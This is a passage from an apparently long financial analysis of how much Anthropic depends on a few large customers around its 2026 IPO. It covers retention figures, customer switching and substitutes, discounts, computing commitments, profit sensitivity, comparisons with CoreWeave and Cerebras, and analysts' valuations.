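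The low starting point also inflates Anthropic's figure. In September 2025 Claude Code had been generally available for only four months, and many companies were still trying it out. Lorica attributes the 900% to customers starting small and expanding. A company that moves from a trial with 20 programmers to regular use by 180 increases its spending ninefold if each programmer uses the same amount, but it can make that move only once. It may also be running a similar trial with OpenAI, and if its spending there rose ninefold too, its preference for Claude did not change.

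Retention also compares spending at only two points, a year apart, so it can miss a recent fall. A customer that spent $1 million a month in September 2025, $15 million in June 2026 and $9 million in September 2026 has a retention rate of 900%, even though it cut its spending by 40% in the last three months.

More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September, according to Lorica. Customers were changing models often, even when they stayed with Anthropic. Each change gives them a chance to compare Claude with its competitors, and Sacra notes that many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out.

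## How a large customer's spending can fall

Anthropic's public filing repeats the leaked draft's warning that customers without long-term contracts could reduce or stop their spending. Kahn reports that the contracts behind much of the company's revenue let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a large customer decides to use Claude less, Anthropic's revenue can therefore fall within weeks.

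### What customers have committed to pay

Under usage billing, a customer owes nothing for tokens it doesn't use. Usage-billed sales brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, according to Sacra.

Anthropic gives customers cheaper tokens if they sign a minimum-spend contract. They can't cancel the contract, but it protects only part of Anthropic's revenue. Suppose a software firm that spends $20 million a month on Claude commits to spend $300 million over three years. If it left on the first day, it would still owe Anthropic $300 million, but three years at $20 million a month would have brought in $720 million. If it kept spending at that rate, it would meet the commitment in 15 months and could then leave.

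Companies report the total of such commitments as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure combines deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for service they haven't yet received, with revenue still to come under contracts that customers can't cancel. The total was $13.8 billion on 30 September 2026, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier.

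The $13.8 billion in commitments equals about 75 days of sales at the third quarter's pace, down from about 85 days in June at the second quarter's pace. Commitments grew by 28% over the summer while quarterly revenue grew by 47%, so a larger share of Anthropic's sales depended on customers continuing to choose Claude.

The figure doesn't show which customers made the commitments. The five largest spent about $3.6 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, even the whole $13.8 billion would cover less than a year of their spending, and other customers surely committed much of it. Total commitments could be somewhat higher, because accounting standards let a company leave out contracts of a year or less. But a commitment from a start-up that runs out of money may be worth very little.

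### Sending requests to another model

Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the two products most often suggested as Anthropic's largest customers in 2025, both let programmers pick a model from a menu or leave the choice to the tool. The tool's maker can therefore move a lot of work to another supplier by changing the default.

Suppose a tool spends $50 million a month on Claude, $35 million of it for users who have never opened the model menu and get Claude by default. If the tool changed its default, that $35 million could go elsewhere within days. Most of the other $15 million would stay, because it is for users who chose Claude.

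Cursor made a change of this kind in August 2025, when it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as its default. Nobody has published the effect on its Claude bill. If Cursor was one of the two largest customers, the rough estimates for that year suggest that the pair's combined spending grew slowly or levelled off afterwards. Copilot moved in the other direction a month later, when Microsoft added an automatic setting to its code editor that mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 for paying Copilot users.

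Companies that use AI in their own work can switch too. Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to an October 2026 report in The Information that Parekh summarises. Many businesses already have the means to do the same. In a report cited by International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026), F5, which sells software for managing network traffic, found that organisations use seven models on average and that 52% combine several. A business whose software already connects to a second model can move work there far more easily than one starting from nothing.

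A customer that offers its users a choice of models can also lose one of Claude's competitors. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November, and that it would withhold new models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Within a day Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote that Anthropic would keep increasing the computing capacity it devoted to Cursor, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026). Programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor now have to pick another model or tool, and some will probably pick Claude.

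### Building a substitute

A large customer can also replace Claude with its own model for some of its work. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so the customer can download a model, train it further on a particular kind of work, and run it on rented machines. According to Sacra, Cursor built Composer 2.5 this way from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot.

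The saving depends on how many tokens the customer uses. If it moves *T* tokens a year to its own model, pays Anthropic a price *p* for each, and could run the substitute for *c*, building one makes sense when:

*T* × (*p* − *c*) > yearly cost of training and maintaining the model

The customers whose departure would hurt Anthropic most also have the best reason to build a substitute for Claude. If a customer spends $550 million a year on Claude and moves half the work to a substitute that costs a third as much to run, it saves about $183 million a year before training costs, enough to pay for a large research team. A customer that spends $5.5 million would save about $1.8 million from the same change, which might pay for a handful of engineers.

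Cursor's reasons became stronger when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, so a competitor of Anthropic now owns Cursor, which may still be one of Anthropic's largest customers. Cursor expects SpaceX's computing capacity to let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run, and it presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early example.

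SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, Fried reports, though either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. No single customer, including Cursor, can have paid Anthropic more than about $3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. SpaceX therefore stands to earn far more from Anthropic than Anthropic earns from Cursor, which gives it good reason to avoid a dispute. But a deal of this kind does not require Cursor to use Claude.

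A customer's own model may handle only some of its work. Cursor could use Composer for short, routine edits and still need Claude for long tasks across many files, where a weaker model's errors build up. Brown promised more capacity two weeks after the purchase closed, which suggests that Cursor's demand for Claude was still growing. This evidence is thin because Brown gave no amount and had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look like the more reliable supplier.

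Open models can reduce Anthropic's revenue even if customers hardly use them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they limit prices without having to win market share. A customer that could run an adequate model for a third of the cost can credibly threaten to switch when it asks Anthropic for a discount.

### Buying from a competitor

Anthropic sells its models to software firms and also sells applications that compete with those firms' products. Spellbook, which makes a contract-drafting tool for lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November 2026 Forbes report that Sacra cites.

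Legal software firms had expected this for months. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released a legal plugin for its Cowork agent that could review contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to vendors whose products added little to the underlying model, because their clients could now save money by buying directly from the model's maker. Pajkovic (2026) concedes part of this point in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, a guide from the legal software firm Spellbook. According to the guide, Claude can edit Word documents with tracked changes and costs a fraction of the price of specialised legal AI, but it lacks market data against which a lawyer could compare a contract's terms.

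A firm in Spellbook's position has two reasons to leave Anthropic. Its spending on Claude helps fund a competing product. Anthropic also controls the firm's largest cost and could, in principle, give its own application better prices or earlier access to new models.

Other firms reacted differently to the same product. Thomson Reuters, a much larger publisher of legal information, rebuilt its CoCounsel assistant on Anthropic's technology, and the plugin led to partnerships with it and its competitor LexisNexis, according to the Law Gazette. Both companies own legal databases that Anthropic cannot easily copy, so they have less to fear from Claude for Legal. Even Spellbook seems to have benefited. Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel*, which draws on an interview with Spellbook's chief executive, reports that publicity about Claude brought the company more requests for demonstrations.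 Spellbook still advertises Claude among the models it offers, so it is probably still a paying customer.

Spellbook is far too small to affect Anthropic's total revenue, but coding tools are probably among Anthropic's largest customers, and Claude Code competes with them directly. A coding tool generally buys Claude at API prices, while a Claude Code user can pay a flat subscription. Parekh reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much usage such subscriptions allow and found that the usage included in Anthropic's $200 monthly plan was worth about five times as much at API prices as that in OpenAI's. A tool that pays by the token can't match such an offer to heavy users without losing money, unless it has a very large discount or a cheaper model. This helps explain why Cursor has put so much effort into Composer.

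The maker of a coding tool also takes a risk if it drops Claude in response, because programmers who want Claude can move to Claude Code, which is the outcome the maker most wants to avoid. It is safer to keep offering Claude and steer other users towards a cheaper model.

### Bargaining for a lower price

A customer can pay Anthropic less without moving any work elsewhere if it gets a price cut or discount. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by roughly $600 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 3.4% of what the quarter's revenue would otherwise have been. Anthropic does not separate price cuts open to everyone from discounts that particular customers negotiated.

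Discounts can't fully explain why the largest customers' spending grew so slowly that summer. Even if the top five had received the entire $600 million in savings, their spending at the old prices would have grown by about 24% instead of the estimated 6%, still far less than the 64% for everyone else. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, they must also have increased their use of Claude more slowly than other customers.

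A lower price increases revenue if customers respond by using enough additional tokens. To break even after cutting its price by a fraction *d*, Anthropic needs usage to rise by:

1 / (1 − *d*) − 1

A 20% discount leaves revenue unchanged if usage rises by 25%, and a 50% discount does so if usage doubles. Many of Anthropic's customers have increased their usage by much more than that in a year, but they might have done so at the old price too, in which case a discount would only reduce revenue.

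The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI has responded by being more flexible. Parekh, citing a later report by The Information, writes that OpenAI also offered discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank. A large customer can ask Anthropic to match such an offer.

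Anthropic usually responds by asking for a commitment in exchange, but not every buyer will agree. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long-term contracts, which would tie them to one supplier while prices and models are changing quickly. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, also argued in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in AI because another company can overtake the leader.

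### Cutting the budget

Complaints about the cost of AI grew louder around the time Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June 2026. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. It also described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A company that spends heavily on Claude and saves little has an obvious reason to reduce that spending. Forrester writes that some organisations had already pulled back.

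Businesses can spend less by limiting who uses Claude, as Meta did when it halved the number of employees on Claude Code. They can also choose a cheaper Claude model. Sacra reports that Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10. Moving the same work from Fable to Opus would cut a customer's bill by 60%, and moving it to Sonnet would cut it by 80%. In either case, the customer would not have moved any work to a competitor.

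*Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays an August report by the Financial Times that customers were choosing Anthropic's less expensive models over its most powerful one. Billing data from Ramp, which issues company credit cards, is consistent with that report. According to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), Opus 4.8 took 28% of what Ramp's clients spent on Claude in July, and the more expensive Fable 5 took only 8%. This doesn't prove that anyone switched to a cheaper model, since many of these customers may never have used Fable. Ramp's 70,000 clients may also differ from Anthropic's largest customers.

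Despite the complaints, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison collects. But spending from new customers and new uses can hide cuts by individual companies. One large buyer could have halved its spending that summer without visibly affecting the total.

### When Anthropic stops the supply

Sometimes a customer's spending falls because Anthropic restricts its access. In early June 2025 Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Cursor, said that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models, with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to keep it for customers likely to stay.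 OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition, another AI company, then bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access.

The episode resembles OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor the following year. In both cases the supplier acted because of who was going to own the coding tool, not because of anything its maker had done. Anthropic responded to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor by promising more capacity, so it does not treat every change of owner as a reason to cut off a customer. Its need for SpaceX's machines may have influenced that choice.

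Anthropic also gives up revenue when it enforces its rules. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least as much as the average top-five customer spent. Fried writes that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, which means sending a model enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

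Anthropic would probably not lose the whole amount if it enforced its terms strictly, because some customers would change their behaviour and others would open new accounts under different names. The figure doesn't show whether the revenue came from a few very large accounts or many small ones. If one of the largest customers turned out to be distilling Claude, Anthropic would have to choose between giving up a billion dollars of sales and risking helping a competitor catch up.

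### What keeps customers with Claude

Anthropic's most important protection against losing a large customer's spending is the quality of its models. A coding tool that switches to a cheaper model that fails more often will save money on tokens, but it may lose those savings when subscribers leave. Anthropic must maintain this quality advantage with every release.

People who use a reseller's product can also ask for Claude by name. The reseller may prefer a cheaper model, but removing Claude would upset users who know the difference. This matters much less for a product such as a customer service bot, whose users rarely know or care which model answers them, so its maker can switch whenever another model performs well enough.

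Customers also take longer to leave because they have to adapt their software to a new model. The delay can be considerable in regulated fields, and Legal Geek's *AI game plans* says that switching models is not a quick decision for legal businesses. Companies that make coding tools have much less to redo, because their tools already support several models and they constantly test new ones.

To leave Claude, a customer that spends more than a billion dollars a year on it needs another supplier with enough spare machines to take over the work, and in a shortage there may not be one. A shortage also reduces the damage to Anthropic if the customer does leave. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing to keep up with demand. If a large customer had left then, Anthropic could have sold the freed capacity to others or bought less short-term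 computing. A departure would do much more harm if Anthropic already had idle machines.

All four protections are probably weakest for a very large software firm with its own model and engineers, and strongest for a regulated company that has built one complicated system around Claude. Anthropic's biggest customers may well be of the first type.

### When lost spending comes back

If a reseller spends less on Claude, some of the money may return to Anthropic by another route. The net loss is:

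net loss = *L* × (1 − *a* × *v*)

Here *L* is the reseller's lost spending, *a* is the share of the affected use that moves to Claude elsewhere, and *v* is what Anthropic earns from the moved use as a fraction of what it earned from that use before.

The size of *a* depends mainly on whether the reseller keeps its users. If programmers leave Cursor because they prefer Claude Code, Cursor's bill falls, but most of the use continues through Anthropic's own product. If Cursor keeps its programmers and gives them Composer, they have little reason to leave, and Anthropic loses almost all the spending.

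*v* is about 1 if the user moves to another tool whose maker pays similar API prices. It may be much lower if the user switches to a Claude subscription. A programmer whose work in a coding tool brought Anthropic $600 a month might do the same work on a $200 Claude plan, so *v* would be one-third. But for a light user who brought in $5 a month and then buys a $20 plan, *v* would be 4.

The table applies the formula to an invented reseller that stops spending $50 million a month on Claude.

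| What happens | *a* | *v* | Comes back | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool changes its default and few users notice | 10% | 1.0 | $5 million | $45 million |
| The tool drops Claude, and those who want it buy Claude subscriptions | 40% | 0.5 | $10 million | $40 million |
| The tool loses its users to Claude Code and other tools that run on Claude | 80% | 0.8 | $32 million | $18 million |

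Some users can also keep using the tool and pay the model's maker directly. When Windsurf lost its access, it let subscribers connect their own Anthropic accounts, which Anthropic billed directly. Cursor's users can do something similar with OpenAI's models, according to Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated. The connection works in Cursor's chat but not for the suggestions that appear as they type. Most people will not bother to open a second account, so this route probably recovers only a small part of the spending.

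Money that returns this way usually comes from thousands of programmers and employers instead of one reseller. Anthropic's customer concentration would therefore fall in all three rows of the table, including the first, where Anthropic loses $45 million a month.

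## What the dependence means for investors

Most of Anthropic's customers can stop buying within weeks, while Anthropic has signed contracts for computing capacity that run until 2045. Kahn warns that this mismatch could squeeze the company badly if business conditions change. When a large customer leaves, Anthropic loses the revenue but still has to pay for most of the machines that served that customer. How much shareholders lose depends on the customer's size and on what Anthropic can do with those machines.

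### Computing commitments and the money to meet them

Anthropic's reported commitments grew by almost three-quarters between the draft prospectus and the November amendments.

| Document | Total commitments | Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported in September | at least $518 billion | not reported |
| Public filing, 26 October | no total given; outside counts of $637 billion to $750 billion | not reported |
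| Amendment of 2 November | about $895.4 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | $70.7 billion |

The yearly figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The lower count for October comes from Tomasz Tunguz of the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, quoted by Fried, and the higher one from Kahn.

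The totals cover different things. The draft's $518 billion was for infrastructure from six partners over a decade, while the November figures include all purchase commitments and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after 30 September. Larger deals with the best-known suppliers explain only about $60 billion of the $377 billion increase. Between the draft and November, Google's contract grew by about $10 billion, Microsoft's grew by about $14 billion, and the most that Anthropic might pay SpaceX rose by $36 billion.

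According to Dina, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the draft's total or had to pay it regardless of usage. Under its contract with Google, for example, Anthropic owes the difference if it spends less than it promised. With a hypothetical minimum of $10 billion a year, a company that needed only $7 billion of computing would still pay $10 billion. While its usage stayed below that minimum, losing a customer would not lower its computing bill.

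The agreement with SpaceX is the main exception, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Cancelling at the expected peak of $3.1 billion a month would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX could also cancel, which would leave Anthropic with too little capacity instead of too much.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. By 30 September, it had $146.6 billion of liquidity to meet its commitments, Nolan reports, including cash, short-term investments and a credit line it could draw on. The share sale in November raised another $91.6 billion, bringing the total to about $238 billion before any spending since September.

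Anthropic has more than enough money to cover the $69.8 billion due in the first year. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace, the company would take in $67.8 billion over twelve months, about $2 billion less than it owes. If its five largest customers, which account for 21% of revenue, also left, the gap would widen to about $16 billion. The September liquidity alone would cover that gap nine times over, although Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs.

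The commitments become harder to meet after the first year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves $381 billion for the following 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, the shortfall by the end of 2030 would reach about $160 billion before salaries, which is two-thirds of the liquidity and share-sale money combined. Anthropic therefore needs to grow, as it acknowledges in the prospectus. A general halt in growth would affect its ability to pay much more than the loss of one customer.

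At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei described how Anthropic tries to limit this risk. According to EconoTimes, he said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects demand to turn out higher about nine times in ten. This is reassuring only if the company's forecasts are good. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion when Amodei spoke, and the company now owes nearly eight times that for a single year of its commitments.

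### How much profit one customer takes with it

The effect of a lost customer on operating profit is:

fall in profit = *L* × (1 − *r*)

*L* is the lost revenue that Anthropic does not regain through another channel. *r* is the share of each lost dollar that Anthropic recovers by avoiding costs or selling the freed capacity to someone else. If it can do neither, *r* is zero and profit falls by *L*.

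By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It spent four times as much on computing for research, which it would need with or without any particular customer. Even if losing a customer saved Anthropic the full 15 cents, it would still lose about 85 cents of profit per dollar of lost sales. If that customer had bought through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic would also save about 16 cents per dollar in fees.

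The $2.4 billion cost was 135% higher than in the first half of 2025, so the cost in that earlier period must have been about $1.0 billion, or 88 cents per dollar of revenue. That left only 12 cents of each dollar from an average customer for research and other expenses. If the two largest customers were typical, they supplied a lot of revenue in early 2025 but very little profit.

The table applies the formula to two cases. In the first, Anthropic loses one of its two 12% customers for all of 2025, when its operating loss was $8.06 billion. In the second, it loses an average top-five customer for the third quarter of 2026. The top five spent $3.56 billion that quarter, an average of $712 million each. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme, was about $2.54 billion, or 15% of revenue.

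| Recovered from each lost dollar | Fall in 2025 profit | Operating loss, 2025 | Fall in third-quarter profit | Adjusted operating profit, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $550 million | $8.61 billion | $712 million | $1.83 billion |
| 15 cents | $468 million | $8.53 billion | $605 million | $1.94 billion |
| 50 cents | $275 million | $8.34 billion | $356 million | $2.19 billion |
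| 85 cents | $83 million | $8.14 billion | $107 million | $2.44 billion |
| The whole dollar | none | $8.06 billion | none | $2.54 billion |

In 2025, losing a customer worth 12% of revenue would have increased the operating loss by at most 7%. In the third quarter of 2026, losing one worth about 4% of revenue could have cut adjusted profit by 28%. Under standard accounting, which includes all expenses, it would have more than doubled the quarter's operating loss, from $567 million to about $1.28 billion. Anthropic depended less on each large customer for its sales by then, but it was close enough to breaking even that losing one could noticeably change the result.

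Losing all five customers would have removed $3.56 billion of revenue, more than Anthropic's adjusted profit. To avoid an adjusted loss, the company would have needed to recover about 29 cents of each dollar of lost revenue.

Anthropic could probably have recovered more than 15 cents per dollar of lost sales that summer. Its $5.0 billion of short-term computing cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes. At 15 cents per dollar of sales, an average top-five customer used about $107 million of computing. If that customer had left, Anthropic could have moved its other work onto the freed machines and let some short-term contracts lapse. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, which is only a guess, Anthropic would have saved $214 million, or 30 cents per dollar of lost sales.

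The last row of the table shows the case where Anthropic has been limiting other customers' use because they want more of Claude than it can supply. When a large customer leaves, the others immediately buy its capacity at the same price, and profit does not change. Profit might rise if the departing customer had a large discount. Growth can also replace the lost revenue quickly. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would replace $712 million in about twelve days.

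Demand for the freed capacity depends a lot on why the customer left. If a software firm leaves because a competitor of Anthropic has bought it, other customers have no reason to buy less, and Anthropic can sell them the tokens. If the firm leaves because OpenAI has released a better model at a lower price, other customers are probably leaving too, and the machines may sit idle. *r* is likely to be lowest when *L* is largest, so investors who look at one departure at a time will underestimate the risk, especially if several of the largest customers sell coding tools.

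Anthropic's own plans also affect *r*. It intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity of its own, which should improve its margins in a normal quarter. But it can't easily drop that capacity when a customer leaves, so the more spending it shifts, the worse its results will be in a bad quarter.

### Research on companies with a few large customers

The accounting rule on 10% customers gives researchers data on thousands of American companies. In *Customer-Base Concentration*, Panos Patatoukas (2012) used these disclosures from the late 1970s to the mid-2000s. He measured concentration with a form of the Herfindahl index that counts only major customers. Companies with more concentrated customer bases earned higher returns on their assets, spent less on selling and administration per dollar of sales, and generated more sales per dollar of assets. Increases in concentration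 also tended to come before gains in efficiency.

Relying on a few large customers can lower costs for a company like Anthropic. One customer paying $550 million needs a single contract and a small support team, while 5,500 customers paying $100,000 each need thousands of contracts. A steady large account may also make it easier to plan how many machines to run. But a large customer can demand a discount that uses up the savings. And while having only a few buyers can help a manufacturer manage its inventory, Anthropic has no inventory to manage.

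The benefit may also take years to arrive. In *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle*, Paul Irvine, Shawn Park and Çelim Yıldızhan (2016) found that concentration was associated with lower profitability early in a relationship and higher profitability once it matured. They attribute this to the money a supplier spends on a new large customer before the relationship pays off. Most of Anthropic's large accounts were very young in 2025, so this finding is a better guide to that year than the average across all companies.

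Concentration can also raise risk. In *Customer Concentration Risk and the Cost of Equity Capital*, Dan Dhaliwal and co-authors (2016) again used American companies' disclosures, and estimated that investors demanded a higher return on a company's shares when its sales were more concentrated. The link was stronger for suppliers that were more likely to lose a major customer or would suffer more from losing one. Lenders seem to react similarly. Murillo Campello and Janet Gao (2017) found that banks set higher interest rates and stricter conditions on loans to companies with concentrated customers.

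These results are compatible with those of Patatoukas, because a business can be more profitable in an ordinary year and also more likely to have a terrible one. It is uncertain which effect is larger for Anthropic. Its customers can leave easily, like those of the suppliers for which Dhaliwal and co-authors found the stronger link, but its largest customers' shares of revenue were modest even in 2025.

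A simple formula shows what a higher required return would do to the company's value. If cash flow grows at a steady rate *g* and investors demand a return *k*, then:

value = next year's cash flow / (*k* − *g*)

PitchBook uses 12% for *k* and 3% for *g* in its research on Anthropic. If concentration added a quarter of a percentage point to *k* (an invented figure), the value would fall by 2.7%, or about $40 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The effect is somewhat larger for a fast-growing company because more of its cash flow lies far in the future, but it is still small compared with the disagreements about Anthropic's growth.

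### CoreWeave and Cerebras

Two other AI companies went public with far more concentrated revenue. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, listed in March 2025. Microsoft supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue, and Microsoft and the next-largest customer together supplied 77%. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, first filed to go public in September 2024. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. When Cerebras filed again in 2026, its largest customer was a university in Abu Dhabi, which supplied 62% of its 2025 revenue, and G42 supplied another 24%.

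| Company and period | Largest customer | Two largest | Herfindahl points from the customers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 12% | 24% | 288 |
| CoreWeave, 2024 | 62% | 77% | about 4,070 |
| Cerebras, first half of 2024 | 87% | not given here | about 7,570 |
| Cerebras, 2025 | 62% | 86% | about 4,420 |

CoreWeave's customers were bound by contract much more tightly than Anthropic's. About 96% of its 2024 revenue came from contracts that committed customers to pay, and it had $15.1 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, nearly eight times that year's sales. Anthropic's $13.8 billion equals about 75 days of sales. Anthropic's investors have to worry about whether many customers will keep choosing Claude next month, whereas CoreWeave's mainly had to worry about whether Microsoft would renew its contracts and whether other customers could afford theirs.

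CoreWeave sold its shares at $40, below the range it had hoped for, and Microsoft grew to about 70% of its revenue in the months after the listing. The shares had still gained 155% by April 2026, according to a market report carried on finanzen.at's *Anthropic Aktie*, which attributes one day's rise to investors welcoming a more varied set of customers. One of the new customers was Anthropic, which had signed a multi-year deal for capacity to run Claude. CoreWeave's diversification therefore depends partly on Anthropic's customers continuing to pay Anthropic.

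Cerebras had a harder time going public because G42, its large customer, was also an investor, and a US national security review of G42's stake delayed the first attempt to list. Cerebras withdrew that filing in October 2025. It signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with OpenAI in January 2026 and went public in May, and its shares rose sharply on the first day. G42's identity caused more trouble than its share of Cerebras's revenue, which gives investors a reason to want the names of large customers as well as their percentages.

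Both companies went public and saw their shares rise despite far higher customer concentration than Anthropic's. This doesn't prove that investors ignore concentration, because both sold shares at a time of enormous demand for AI computing and might have received a higher price with more customers.

### What analysts think Anthropic is worth

Most analysts give customer concentration little weight in their valuations. They disagree mostly about how large the AI market will become and how much of its revenue Anthropic will keep after paying for computing.

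*Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) sets out a base case with more and less favourable scenarios. Morningstar kept its estimate on the first day of trading and was confident that Anthropic would do well on adoption, capabilities and capturing value. All three relate to large customers, and a company captures little value if its biggest buyers can keep bargaining down its prices.

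*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), published two days after the public filing, gives a slightly lower valuation of $1.48 trillion. It assumes that revenue approaches $1 trillion by 2036 and that the operating margin is a little over 27%, according to 金融界. To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow by about 31% a year from the third quarter's pace. Damodaran's estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. Given that range, losing a customer worth $3 billion a year would matter little unless it were an early sign of the worst case.

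Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst who runs a research firm whose clients include technology companies, is among the most optimistic. Fried quotes him saying "we are so early", based on the roughly $1.5 trillion a year that businesses outside China spend on software. If Anthropic can sell to many more of those businesses, its current largest customers will become steadily less important.

According to Fried, Tunguz sees a case for a very high valuation because Anthropic grew quickly at a high margin and made an operating profit. His case against it is that Anthropic has enormous computing commitments and no guarantee that customers will stay. Before the accounts were public, Tunguz (2026) explained in *AI at Discount* why private investors were paying less per dollar of expected revenue for Anthropic than stock market investors were paying for Palantir, a data analysis company that was growing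 more slowly. He listed the need for capital, doubts about profitability, unpredictable growth and political risk. He did not list customer concentration, though losing a large customer would worsen the first three. As a venture capitalist, Tunguz benefits when investors value young software companies highly.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook was more cautious in an interview with Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He argued that to justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have to turn a surge in usage into lasting revenue and raise its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) from an estimated 44% to 70%. He also wanted to see customers settle on Anthropic instead of switching back and forth between it and OpenAI.

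The 44% is hard to compare with the figures in the prospectus because PitchBook derived it from Anthropic's total spending on computing. The margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85% if only the cost of serving customers is counted. The 85% is the better guide to what Anthropic loses when one customer leaves, since research spending continues, while the 44% is more useful for judging whether the whole business can cover its costs.

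In June, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's value at $180 billion to $290 billion in its bear case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in its bull case. PitchBook rates Anthropic's position in coding very highly but also calls it a concentration risk, because revenue would come from a narrower base if companies' spending on coding stopped growing. This dependence on coding probably matters more than any single customer's share of revenue.

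The lowest valuation comes from the research firm New Constructs, which argued that Anthropic may be worth $144 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports the firm's calculation that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035. The $144 billion valuation is only about twice annualized third-quarter revenue, which seems very low for a company whose quarterly sales rose more than twelvefold in a year, but it would be reasonable if most of that revenue turned out to be temporary.

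Morningstar owns PitchBook, so Khan and Rolfes work for the same group and their views are not fully independent. Both companies sell research to investors. New Constructs does too, and a striking verdict also brings it attention. The 22 banks that managed the share sale have a more direct interest, because they earned fees from it and may want more business from Anthropic. Investors should consider that interest when reading recommendations from the banks' analysts.

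### Why the share price does not settle the matter

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The share price moved a great deal over the next two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from the offer price |
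|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | |
| 19 November, first close | just over $97 | +17% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, during trading | $122.14 | +47% |

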